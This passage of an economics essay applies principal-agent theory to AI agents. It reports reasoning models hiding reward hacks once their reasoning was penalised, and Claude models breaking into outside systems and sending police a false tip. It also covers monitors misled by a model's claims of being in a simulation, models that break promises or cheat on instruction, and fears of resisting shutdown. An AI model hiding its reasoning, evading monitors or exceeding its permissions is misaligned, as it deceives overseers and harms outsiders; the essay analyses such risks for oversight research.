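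Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

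The drop in vocabulary exaggerates the drop in openness. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone relying on word counts would have thought hacking was declining fast.

It was one small run, but Google could compare it with a similar run without visibility of the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Overseers still read the reasoning but attach no reward or penalty to it, which is in effect Holmström and Milgrom's bonus of zero.

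Google's run comes fairly close to contradicting Eisenhardt's proposition that agents serve principals better when the principals are better informed. But the comparison run suggests that the damage came from penalising the information, and economists had warned against that in 1991.

The run also shows a signal becoming less useful while people might still be relying on it. An overseer who read all the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. In the running example, a check that deteriorated by that much would still be worth 13.7, down from 15.9. The bigger danger is that the principal doesn't notice the deterioration. If she still offers a bonus of 13.4, which was enough at the old catch rate, the agent gets 0.8 from working and 2.4 from shirking, so he shirks. She ends up with 47.6, less than if she had offered no bonus. Dütting and colleagues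 list this sensitivity to wrong inputs as a shortcoming of optimal contracts.

### The price of checking AI

AI agents produce far more work than people can read. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of what the models wrote and did, and missed an incident from January. It found that incident only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

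Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A person who read one flagged transcript a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. One minute is a low estimate, since the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

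A larger volume of work raises the total cost of monitoring, but complete records and AI reviewers greatly reduce the cost per job. Few employers could review everything their staff wrote and did months earlier. Anthropic's search also saved money in the same way as the contracts that Saig and colleagues propose, because fewer than 2% of transcripts reached the more expensive stage.

Investigators can also rerun an AI agent with different evidence to see what it would have done, whereas with a human employee they can only guess. Anthropic did this by restarting its models from chosen points in the transcripts. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that this was false, its behaviour hardly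 changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often once it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Copies make monitoring cost even less, because a test of one copy gives information about all the others. If a test costs 12,000 and is as good as the check worth 12.1 a job, it pays for itself after about 1,000 jobs. But an AI system may behave differently at work than in a test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was a simulation, which was true in this case. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

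### What the checks catch

Opacity affects how often monitors catch misbehaviour more than it affects the cost of monitoring. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the ones designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

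Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Asking Claude directly was not much more reliable, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

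Tools that read a model's internal activity could supply a signal that doesn't depend on the model's own account. In the Mythos 5 case, they gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported that frontier AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

Economists call it signal jamming when agents distort the signals their principals rely on. In the usual models, the principal expects the distortion and allows for it. Anthropic did so only after its first report, so its experience in July is closer to the models of unaware principals.

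### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

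In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented tip through the police form, claiming to recall someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The notification went to spam, and the police did not pass the tip on for investigation. Neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in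 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Here the action was hidden in an unusual sense, because Anthropic had a record of it from the beginning but nobody noticed it for 72 days. Complete logs make something easier to find once people know what to look for, but people still have to decide to look. Even then, a reviewer who compared Claude's conduct with its instructions might not have flagged the tip, since the instructions didn't rule it out.

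Delay matters more when the agent is fast. In 72 days, a person who does ten jobs a day finishes 720, while an AI agent that does 1,000 a day finishes 72,000. Automatic checks can keep up with the agent, but they catch only what they are designed to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that check its released models' inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, which doesn't include making up a witness statement. When Anthropic disclosed the case in October, it said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

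### Changes of number and changes of assumption

The speed and volume of an AI's work determine how many checks the principal needs and how soon. Logs, reruns and copies make each check easier. Opacity reduces the share of bad conduct that a check catches, and tools for reading the AI's internal activity may raise that share again. All of these are changes in quantity, which an economist could put into the hidden-action model without altering its structure.

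A cheaper check can leave the principal better off even if it catches less shirking. Suppose the original check costs 10 and catches half of all shirking, which leaves her 2.1 ahead. A check that costs 1 and catches only a fifth is worth 6.7, which leaves her 5.7 ahead. For routine work, AI agents could therefore turn out cheaper to supervise than people, even if each check misses more.

That comparison assumes that shirking is the worst thing the agent can do. If a single action could cost the principal 10,000, and a check could stop it in time, the better check would reduce her expected loss from each attempt to 5,000 and the cheaper one only to 8,000, so the difference in their prices would hardly matter.

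The agents in Anthropic's incidents weren't shirking either. The company describes recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. The multitask model offers a plausible explanation, because finishing a task is easy to score and restraint is not. The evidence is incomplete, since Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that accompanied the recklessness, and that reasoning did not become more common during the training runs the company examined. If the explanation is right, though, Holmström and Milgrom had already extended the basic model to cover this kind of behavior.

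This evidence casts doubt on two of the theory's assumptions: that the principal knows how much her checks miss, and that she can judge what they reveal. It does not reverse any of the theory's conclusions.

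## Agents with no stake of their own and no exit option

The hidden-action model needs an agent who wants the bonus and dislikes the work. The investor had to offer her trader $10,000 for a good year because research cost him $3,000 worth of effort. Suppose she replaces him with an AI system that has no use for money and doesn't mind doing research. If v is the value the agent places on a dollar and c is what the effort costs it, the incentive constraint is

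0.8vB − c ≥ 0.5vB.

With v and c both at zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any bonus, so the investor's bonus no longer influences the system. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants, so taken literally, the model implies that she has a perfect trader for the price of electricity. But whether the system does the research depends on its training and instructions, which the model leaves out.

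The system can't resign, so the participation constraint no longer applies too. This seems to help the investor further, since an agent with no alternative has to accept whatever terms she sets.

### Remedies designed for people

Kolt argues that agency law and agency theory were developed for human agents, and that their usual remedies work less well on AI. Incentives work only if the agent wants something the principal can give. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." Penalties such as fines and prison deter only those who care about money or freedom. The principal can still dismiss an AI agent, though Kolt warns that this may be expensive if the agent runs something important, and difficult if it resists shutdown.

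Dismissal also loses part of its function. The trader's $1,000 rent gave him a reason to behave, because he would lose it along with the job. An AI system with no stake in its job has nothing to lose, so switching it off can still remove a bad agent, but the threat of doing so doesn't deter bad behavior.

Monitoring doesn't obviously require the agent to want anything, and Kolt's doubts about it mostly concern speed and skill. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find it circular to ask people to check systems that are supposed to outperform people. AI monitors could keep pace, but they may share the faults of the systems they check. The agent's lack of a stake also changes the value of monitoring. In the earlier example, a check was valuable only because it let the principal pay a smaller bonus. If the agent ignores bonuses, a check is worth only what the principal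 gains by stopping or redoing bad work.

Kolt doubts that giving AI agents some self-interest would help, and draws on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who pointed out that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Developers would have created the problem that agency law tries to solve. A system that valued its own freedom would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

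### Incompetence and mistaken aims

Kolt also thinks incentives often target the wrong problem. When a customer service system gives a wrong answer about company policy in an unfamiliar situation, the problem is incompetence rather than disloyalty, so a bonus wouldn't help.

This is true of many human employees. Kolt notes that the management scholar John Hendry made a similar observation about people in *The Principal's Other Problems* (2002), whose subtitle calls it "honest incompetence". Agency theory also covers it. If the trader's research raised the chance of a good year only from 0.50 to 0.52, the investor would have to offer him $150,000 to do it, and she should look for someone better at the job. Her problem is then hidden information. The usual tests and trial periods may be less reliable for AI, since Kolt says AI agents are particularly likely to fail on tasks outside their training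 data, and a trial of familiar tasks wouldn't reveal that.

Hendry's subtitle also mentions the specification of objectives. Developers can try to train the right aims into an AI system, whereas employers have to take people's aims largely as they are, so AI might seem to have an advantage here. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps agency theory's vocabulary of delegation but drops the assumption that the agent has interests of its own. It replaces that assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that an AI agent may have picked up dispositions that diverge from what the principal set out.

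Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, who can't approve each reply without defeating the purpose of having a secretary. They propose that she write down rules, values and the conditions under which the system must ask her, then revise them after inspecting its logs. A human secretary would pick up much of this from professional training and conversation, but they say there is no guarantee that a conversation will change an AI system's underlying dispositions.

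The source of the divergence affects the remedy. An investor can cancel a trader's commission on risky shares, but would need the developer to retrain a system that prefers those shares because of its training data. An economist could reply that the source otherwise hardly matters, because the trader and the system make the same trades. Training is also a kind of incentive scheme, with scores in place of bonuses, and the system may learn to pursue either the developers' intended aim or the score itself.

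### Whether AI systems respond to rewards

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, ran an early test with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They instructed a shopping assistant to serve its customers and also to represent the oil company Shell, to which it was "deeply committed". The assistant had to choose between a Tesla and a petrol Porsche for a customer who had $50,000 and preferred an electric car. They varied who would read the assistant's explanation of its choice. GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche in 62% to 77% of trials when Shell would see the explanation, and in at most 9% when it wouldn't. GPT-4 nearly always chose the Porsche.

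The older model behaved as if Shell's opinion mattered to it, although nobody had offered it anything. But the experimenters had written the conflict into the instructions, so the result doesn't show that the model had interests of its own. Both models are also long out of date.

More recently, Su (2026) tested the promise of a reward in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. Half of the runs included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With a small model on 60 tasks, there were 54 correct answers without the message and 52 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Su also tried giving valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to think, and allowing every task an outside check and one retry. Success on calendar scheduling, the hardest kind of task, rose from 9 out of 15 to 15 out of 15, while costs across all the tasks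 were 4.8 times as high.

The experiment doesn't establish Su's claim that resources, unlike words, motivate agents. The extra resources included a different model, which could do better work without being more motivated. The small model had also solved every task outside scheduling, which left little room for the promised bonus to help. Nobody paid the models, and although extra computing capacity might serve as a wage, it could do so only for a system that wants it.

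Su shares Oliver's worry about self-interest. An agent that values its continued operation has a reason to work well, but also to protect itself from termination.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some AI systems have something like a stake. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training and used an automatic grader to score the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

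The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, manuals and meeting transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so the model couldn't copy its behaviour from them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test.

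Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that wanted the task finished, and 24% if they described one that wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

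The later version may just have learned the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues set other authorities against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, on harmless coding style choices. The balance between those authorities changed comparatively little during training, while the grader's influence grew.

They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another research group had taught, through training, to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so the size of the effect in released models is uncertain.

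The late version of o3 is a fairly familiar kind of agent in agency theory. Its belief about what earns a high score affects its conduct much as a bonus affects the trader's, so the incentive constraint applies again. The developer also gives up nothing by awarding a high score. In the earlier example, a principal who could motivate the agent with a score and pay only the cost of effort would keep 70 on average instead of 53.3.

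But what the scores measure matters more when an agent responds to them more strongly. An agent that pursues only its score is like the teacher who spends all ten hours on test practice. Developers also face a problem of hidden information, because an honest model and a score-seeking one get the same scores in training. Højmark and colleagues have in effect built a screening test to separate them, but they are unsure whether it will keep working on models that can detect when someone has tampered with their beliefs.

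### The supplier's stake

The company that supplies an AI system has a financial stake in its work, whether or not the system has a stake of its own. Suppliers often charge by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) describe how this tempts a supplier to lengthen answers, "overthink" simple problems, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. Saig and colleagues studied the problem of secret switching.

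Suppose a supplier charges 2 cents per thousand tokens. Running the model it advertises costs 1 cent per thousand, and running a cheaper one costs 0.2. If a job needs 10,000 tokens, an honest supplier earns 20 cents, spends 10 and keeps 10. A supplier that pads the work to 30,000 tokens keeps 30. One that secretly uses the cheaper model without padding keeps 18, and one that does both keeps 54.

A higher price doesn't help, because a supplier that secretly switches models collects exactly what an honest one does. Hermalin and Katz showed that no payment is enough in that case. Raising the price per token also makes padding more profitable. A flat monthly fee would remove the reward for padding, but it would give the supplier a reason to skimp, since every token would cost it money and earn it nothing.

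Sreenivas and Larson propose paying the supplier a share of the value of the result. In their model, the supplier secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens, x. Accuracy rises with x and then levels off:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. Running a model is worthwhile for the supplier only if its share exceeds a threshold τ, which equals the cost per token divided by Mk. If only one model existed, the customer's best offer would be a share of √τ.

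Suppose, as an invented example, that each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer. The good model can reach 90% accuracy and has a threshold of 9%, while the cheap one can reach 60% and has a threshold of 4%. If the customer could insist on the good model, she would offer the supplier a 30% share and keep 44.1. But at 30% the supplier does better by secretly running the cheap model, which leaves her with 36.4. The supplier switches to the good model only when its share reaches about 42%, which leaves her with 41.2. This is still her best choice, because if she settled for the cheap model she would offer 20% and keep only 38.4. Because the supplier can hide which model it runs, she keeps 2.9 less than if she could insist on the good one.

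Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to six pairs of freely available AI models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simulated customers and suppliers that learned by trial and error settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. The remedy requires a customer who can measure accuracy, which is much easier for a mathematics problem than for legal advice.

This case fits within agency theory because the supplier that owns the AI has the stake that the AI lacks. The supplier wants money and hides its actions like any other agent, though Sreenivas and Larson had to extend the standard model, which doesn't let the agent choose its technology.

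### Shadow principals

A supplier can also influence what its AI does for other people. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses “shadow principals” to mean the companies that design, build and market AI agents. She describes their influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, and says it continues even while the agent is supposedly acting for its user. If the investor asks her system for the fund with the lowest fees, but the developer has trained it to favour funds from a business partner, the investor may be unable to tell whose wishes decided the trade.

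Developers can create such conflicts without a commercial motive. Phelps and Ranson point out that OpenAI shaped GPT-3.5's behaviour using the judgments of just 40 contractors, while millions of people with different values used the model. They conclude that training can't remove the principal-agent problem, because a model's trained preferences will inevitably conflict with those of some users.

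Economic models of common agency, in which one agent serves several principals, usually assume that each principal knows about the others. A user may not know what the AI's developer has asked for, so she resembles the unaware principals in Auster and Pavoni's work. Lee argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for such principals, but she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

Kolt discusses possible tools such as requiring AI agents to tell users about conflicts of interest, or having courts presume that an agent was disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. He concedes that turning a legal duty of loyalty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. An agent's explanation would also be weak evidence, given how misleading Claude's own account of its security incidents was.

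### An agent that cannot leave

In the standard model, a worse alternative for the agent can help the principal but never hurt her. Suppose the investor's trader could clear $10,000 a year elsewhere. She would need to offer him a bonus of $16,250 for a good year, or $13,000 a year on average. If he had no alternative, a bonus of $10,000 would be enough, and her average cost would fall to $8,000. She could not offer less, because a smaller bonus would not give him enough reason to do the research. The same $10,000 bonus would be needed if his alternative were worth anything less than $5,000 a year.

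If the trader could neither leave nor refuse a fine, she could do even better by paying him nothing and fining him $10,000 for every bad year. He would still do the research. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) extends the principal-agent model to employers who use force to make refusal worse for the worker. In the model, coerced workers work harder, but total welfare falls. Agency theory therefore already includes agents who have no exit, although fines would have no effect on an AI system that didn't care about them.

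The supplier can leave even if its AI can't. Some models produce many tokens of reasoning before they have any chance of being right. Those tokens cost money, so in Sreenivas and Larson's model they raise the share that the supplier needs to break even. If the good model in the earlier example used as many tokens to warm up as it then needed to reach 63% of its best accuracy, the minimum share would rise from 9% to about 28%. No supplier would want the work if a customer offered less.

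The standard model leaves out what a principal learns when an agent leaves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman treated departures and complaints as two ways an organisation learns that it is getting worse. He argued that people listen more carefully to a complaint when the person making it might leave. He also saw that exit can do harm, since the most demanding members may leave first and the organisation then stops hearing their complaints.

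Suppose that in one year out of ten, the investor tells her trader to put all $100,000 into a fund that turns out to be fraudulent. A trader with a good alternative refuses 60% of the time, and his refusal makes her think again, which saves her $6,000 a year on average. If a trader with no alternative always obeys, she pays him $5,000 less but loses that $6,000, so she is $1,000 a year worse off with the agent who can't leave.

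The example depends on the investor not knowing something that the trader knows. If she could recognise the fraud herself, she would gain nothing from his refusal. It also assumes that only an agent with an alternative objects. Developers could train an AI system to object without giving it anywhere to go, so the empirical question is how readily AI systems refuse. (The investor's own ability to leave is a separate matter.)

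### Refusing to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared human and machine agents that received instructions to cheat. In one task, a participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every point reported, so reporting all sixes paid best. In another, participants had to declare money they had earned, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

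In the first experiments, which tested the principals, about 95% of people reported honestly when they did the die task themselves. The share who were honest fell to about 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about half when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People seem to find it easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to spell it out.

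In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, even though they earned more if they complied. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Giving each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other made little difference in the die task.

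The researchers tried to make the models more honest by adding reminders. The most effective was a statement at the end of the user's instructions that the model was not permitted to misreport the die under any circumstances. General reminders worked less well, and in the die task three of the four models still mostly cheated with every reminder except the explicit prohibition. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that task-specific prohibitions are hard to use at scale, because somebody has to foresee each form of cheating. A principal who wants the model to cheat is also unlikely to add one.

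The stakes were a few cents, and the percentages may be quite different today because developers have since replaced the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI systems can also refuse requests. When Phelps and Ranson's customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film and said that a romantic comedy would also be fine, both models chose the comedy every time. But that assistant represented OpenAI and its ethical guidelines. Unlike a clerk's refusals, which follow his own conscience, an AI system's refusals depend largely on its developer, who can change them for every copy at once.

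That difference matters most when a plan needs many agents. Suppose a scheme requires ten clerks, each with an independent 40% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is about 1 in 10,000. For ten AI agents that each comply 95% of the time, it is about 60% if they decide independently and 95% if they are copies that always decide alike. Principals with time and plenty of candidates can improve their chance of success by replacing clerks who refuse, but each replacement takes effort and adds another person who knows about the scheme.

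### Whose loss it is

For a principal who wants false reports, an agent's refusal to cheat is an agency cost. An obedient machine removes that cost, and the loss falls on the Red Cross, which was not a party to the arrangement. In the investor's case, the refusal protected the principal herself. Agency theory can handle her case by assuming that the agent has private information about whether an instruction is wise, which makes the agent's willingness to take the job a useful signal. The theory can also describe the Red Cross's loss, but only as harm to an outsider.

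In the investor's case, a worse alternative for the agent hurts the principal, which never happens in the simplest model. This isn't specific to AI, since the same would be true of a trader too deep in debt to resign. An AI system that reliably warned the investor would remove the problem.

The effect on outsiders is closer to what Köbis and colleagues fear, and to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers have always needed some cooperation from clerks and soldiers. A ruler is both the citizens' agent and the officials' principal. When officials obey more reliably, the ruler's agency losses fall, but the citizens lose one check on the ruler.

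## Overseers who lose the competence to judge the work

The investor in the fraud example couldn't recognise a bad fund herself, so she needed a trader who might refuse. More monitoring wouldn't have helped, because she would have approved the fund even after reading its prospectus and watching every trade.

The hidden-action model covers a principal who can't see the work but would recognize good work if she saw it. A principal with a knowledge asymmetry can see the work but lacks the skill to judge it, like a patient looking at her own X-ray. A principal with lost competence once had that skill but gradually lost it by delegating. Suppose the investor chose her own shares for ten years, then let an AI system choose them for another ten, and now can't tell whether its reasoning makes sense.

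### Buying from someone who knows more

Economists are familiar with agents who know more than the people who hire them. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *The Economics of Agency* (1985) that patients go to physicians because physicians know more than they do. A patient could close that gap only by training as a physician, which would remove the need to hire one. Anurag Sharma developed the point in *Professional as Agent* (1997) by distinguishing between a client not knowing what a professional did and not knowing how the job should be done. He argued that professional standards and scrutiny by colleagues help restrain professionals where clients can't.

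Sometimes the buyer can't judge the work even after it's done. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have fixed it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such cases in 1973, and economists now call these services credence goods, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust. The seller may do too much, do too little, or charge for work he never did.

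The right prices can protect a buyer who knows nothing about cars. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic $100 and a major one costs him $400. If he charges $150 and $600, he makes $50 on the minor repair and $200 on the major one, so he has a reason to tell every customer that she needs the major repair. If he charges $150 and $450, he makes $50 either way and has no financial reason to lie. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that equal margins can remove this incentive if the customer can verify which repair he carried out, even if she doesn't know which one the car needed.

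Most buyers also rely on other protections, and these differ in how much they depend on people who know the job:

- Licensing depends on examiners who can tell a competent practitioner from an incompetent one.
- Peer review depends on colleagues who do similar work, and a second opinion depends on at least one more expert.
- Reputation needs no experts if bad work eventually shows, as when a roof leaks. With a credence good it may never show, and customers end up passing on one another's guesses.
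- Liability for negligence usually depends on expert witnesses, who tell the court what a careful practitioner would have done. Strict liability makes the provider pay for harm however careful he was, so the court needs to know only what the harm was and what caused it.

A patient who can't judge her surgeon relies on other surgeons to do it, which works as long as they stay competent. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of bad recommendations. Both will miss a given bad recommendation 9% of the time. If years of relying on AI have cut each reviewer's catch rate to 40%, both will miss it 36% of the time.

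Licensing boards and courts would draw on the same weakened profession. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar pattern in the hypothetical case of a superintelligent AI with authority over part of government. Checks on experts work independently when the experts know somewhat more than the people they serve, but begin to fail together when the gap becomes extreme, because they all need the same capacity for oversight. The argument is purely theoretical, but it points out that the usual remedies for knowledge asymmetry take this capacity for granted.

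### How delegation can use up skill

Engineers and psychologists noticed long ago that automation can erode the skills of the people who supervise it, an effect Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In 2009, an Air France jet stalled and crashed into the Atlantic after its automatic flight system switched control back to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, investigators listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes.

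Two recent papers turn this effect into equations. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a worker who faces a stream of similar tasks. Let s be her skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, d the share of tasks she delegates, and a the skill of the AI. Then

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f × d × s]

change in d = k × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²],

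where f is the speed of forgetting and k is how quickly she changes her habits.

The term (1 − d)(1 − s) represents learning. She learns only from tasks she does herself, and she learns faster when she has more left to learn. The term f × d × s represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates. The factor s(1 − s) slows all change near both ends of the scale, so someone with almost no skill regains it slowly. In the delegation equation, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure her error and the AI's. She delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller.

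If she kept the delegated share fixed, her skill would settle at

(1 − d)/(1 − d + f × d)

wherever it started. With f at 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that is 0.54. But if she adjusts the share to her results, Huang and Vishnoi prove that she ends up at one of two extremes, apart from a few starting points balanced exactly between them. She either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses all her skill and delegates everything.

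The two workers in the table both start with a skill of 0.4 and differ only in how much they delegate at first. The table uses the paper's default settings (a = 0.5, f = 2, k = 3).

| Time | Skill if she starts at 30% | Share delegated | Skill if she starts at 10% | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.57 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.73 | 4% |
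| 10 | 0.11 | over 99% | 0.86 | under 1% |

The worker who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks improves at first, since she still does most of them herself. But the AI's work is better than hers, so she keeps delegating more, and at about 40% she starts forgetting faster than she learns. The worker who starts at 10% becomes better than the AI soon after time 1 and then delegates less to it.

For a worker with a skill of 0.4, the threshold between the two outcomes is delegating about 24% of her work. Huang and Vishnoi show that a more capable AI lowers this threshold. If the AI's skill were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be about 5%, and the worker who started by delegating 10% of her work would lose her skill too.

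The worker's own choices make the decline permanent here. If somebody took the AI away at time 10, her skill would return to 0.4 in a little more than two units of time. But she cuts back on using the AI only when her own work is better than the AI's, and it will never be better without practice.

### A threshold for whole societies

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply similar equations to a population. In the same letters,

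change in s = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − d) − β × s × d

change in d = d(1 − d) × [γ(a − s) + δ × D],

where D is the average share that everyone delegates. The Greek letters set the speeds of learning (α) and forgetting (β) and the strength of the two reasons to delegate, which are the AI's advantage (γ) and social pressure (δ). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill from nothing.

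Social pressure can lead people to delegate work they do better than the AI. If γ and δ are equal, for example, a person whose skill is 0.1 higher than the AI's will still delegate more each period once the average share passes 10%.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some randomness in their behaviour. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85 and call it a hypothesis generated by the model. The threshold depends heavily on the randomness. In the equations without it, a skilled population that delegates little stays skilled until the AI's capability reaches 1, whereas in the simulation chance pushes people out of that state earlier.

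They also say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own model doesn't support this. They estimate in their supplement that, with all AI switched off, people with no skill would take about 2,000 time units to reach half of full skill. However, a sensitivity test in the same paper gives 78 units for recovery, and solving the equation with the stated settings gives about 92. The 2,000 figure seems to assume that relearning stays as slow as it is at the start, when it actually speeds up as skill returns. Each simulation lasts 200 units, so people would relearn the skill in less than half the length of a simulation.

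We can't infer much from either model about how good the final output will be, because in both, anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill and so eventually beats any imperfect AI. If an AI is permanently better than the best human, people who delegate to it may get better work for as long as it serves them well, but they lose the ability to notice when it doesn't.

Huang and Vishnoi also assume an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, who always grades the work correctly, so their model doesn't cover the case where the evaluator's competence declines too. They come closest in a variant where the worker misjudges the AI. A worker who overestimates the AI can lose her skill from starting points that would otherwise have been safe.

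### What studies of skill loss have measured

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

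They compared only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

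But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

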